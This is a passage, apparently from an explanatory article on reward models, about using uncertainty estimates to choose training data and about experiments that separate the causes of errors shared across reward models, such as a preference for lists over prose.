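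The method of estimating uncertainty may also matter less than the model it is applied to. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares common methods, including ensembles of score heads, by how often they are confidently right and confidently wrong. The model's size and the network it started from made the most difference. Most earlier researchers started from general pretrained models, and the results suggest they would have done better with models already tuned for reward modeling.

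Researchers have also used uncertainty to choose training data for the assistant itself, and *RewardUQ* lists several such studies. In a pilot by Afrin and Shihab, training on high-disagreement prompts instead of random ones raised the assistant's score from an outside reward model by 0.023. With only three training runs, the 95% interval was from −0.023 to 0.069, so the effect could be a useful gain or a small loss.

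### Tracing a common error to its source

Suppose five reward models all favor lists, but careful readers prefer prose when given the same content in both forms. The readers' choices would show that the models share an error, but not what caused it. Lists might have appeared mainly in the more complete answers in the training pairs. The models might have inherited the preference from their pretrained networks, just as reward models built on Llama and Gemma inherit different leanings towards words like "freedom" and "love". Or the workers who labeled the data might have habitually chosen whatever looked well organized.

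To separate these causes, researchers have to change one thing at a time. Training each reward model on a different set of comparisons from similar workers would test whether the error depends on a particular sample. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind by Bai and colleagues, who trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, optimized a language model against one and measured the results with the other. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the language model moved further from its starting point. The gap measures only the errors that the two reward models don't share. Both came from language models pretrained on the same text, so the gap would miss any errors they both got from that text.

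Eisenstein and colleagues changed the random seed, but pretraining on different text would test the influence of pretraining more thoroughly. Using models from different companies may not be enough. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit by Kohli in which nine language-model judges from seven families were together worth only about two independent votes. To test for judging habits, researchers could have people with more time and better instructions label the same pairs, then retrain the models.

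Disagreement between reward models can be more conclusive than agreement. If two of the five models consistently score prose above lists when readers prefer prose, and all five learned from the same pairs with the same method, then that data and method can produce a reward model that gets this preference right. The other three models' errors therefore don't show that a network that outputs a single score is unable to learn it.

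If an error persisted with new comparisons, different pretraining text and more careful judges, it would be much better evidence of missing structure. But all the models would still give each response a single score and learn it from pairwise choices, so researchers would have to change both the single score and the pairwise training before concluding that the networks couldn't represent what readers want.
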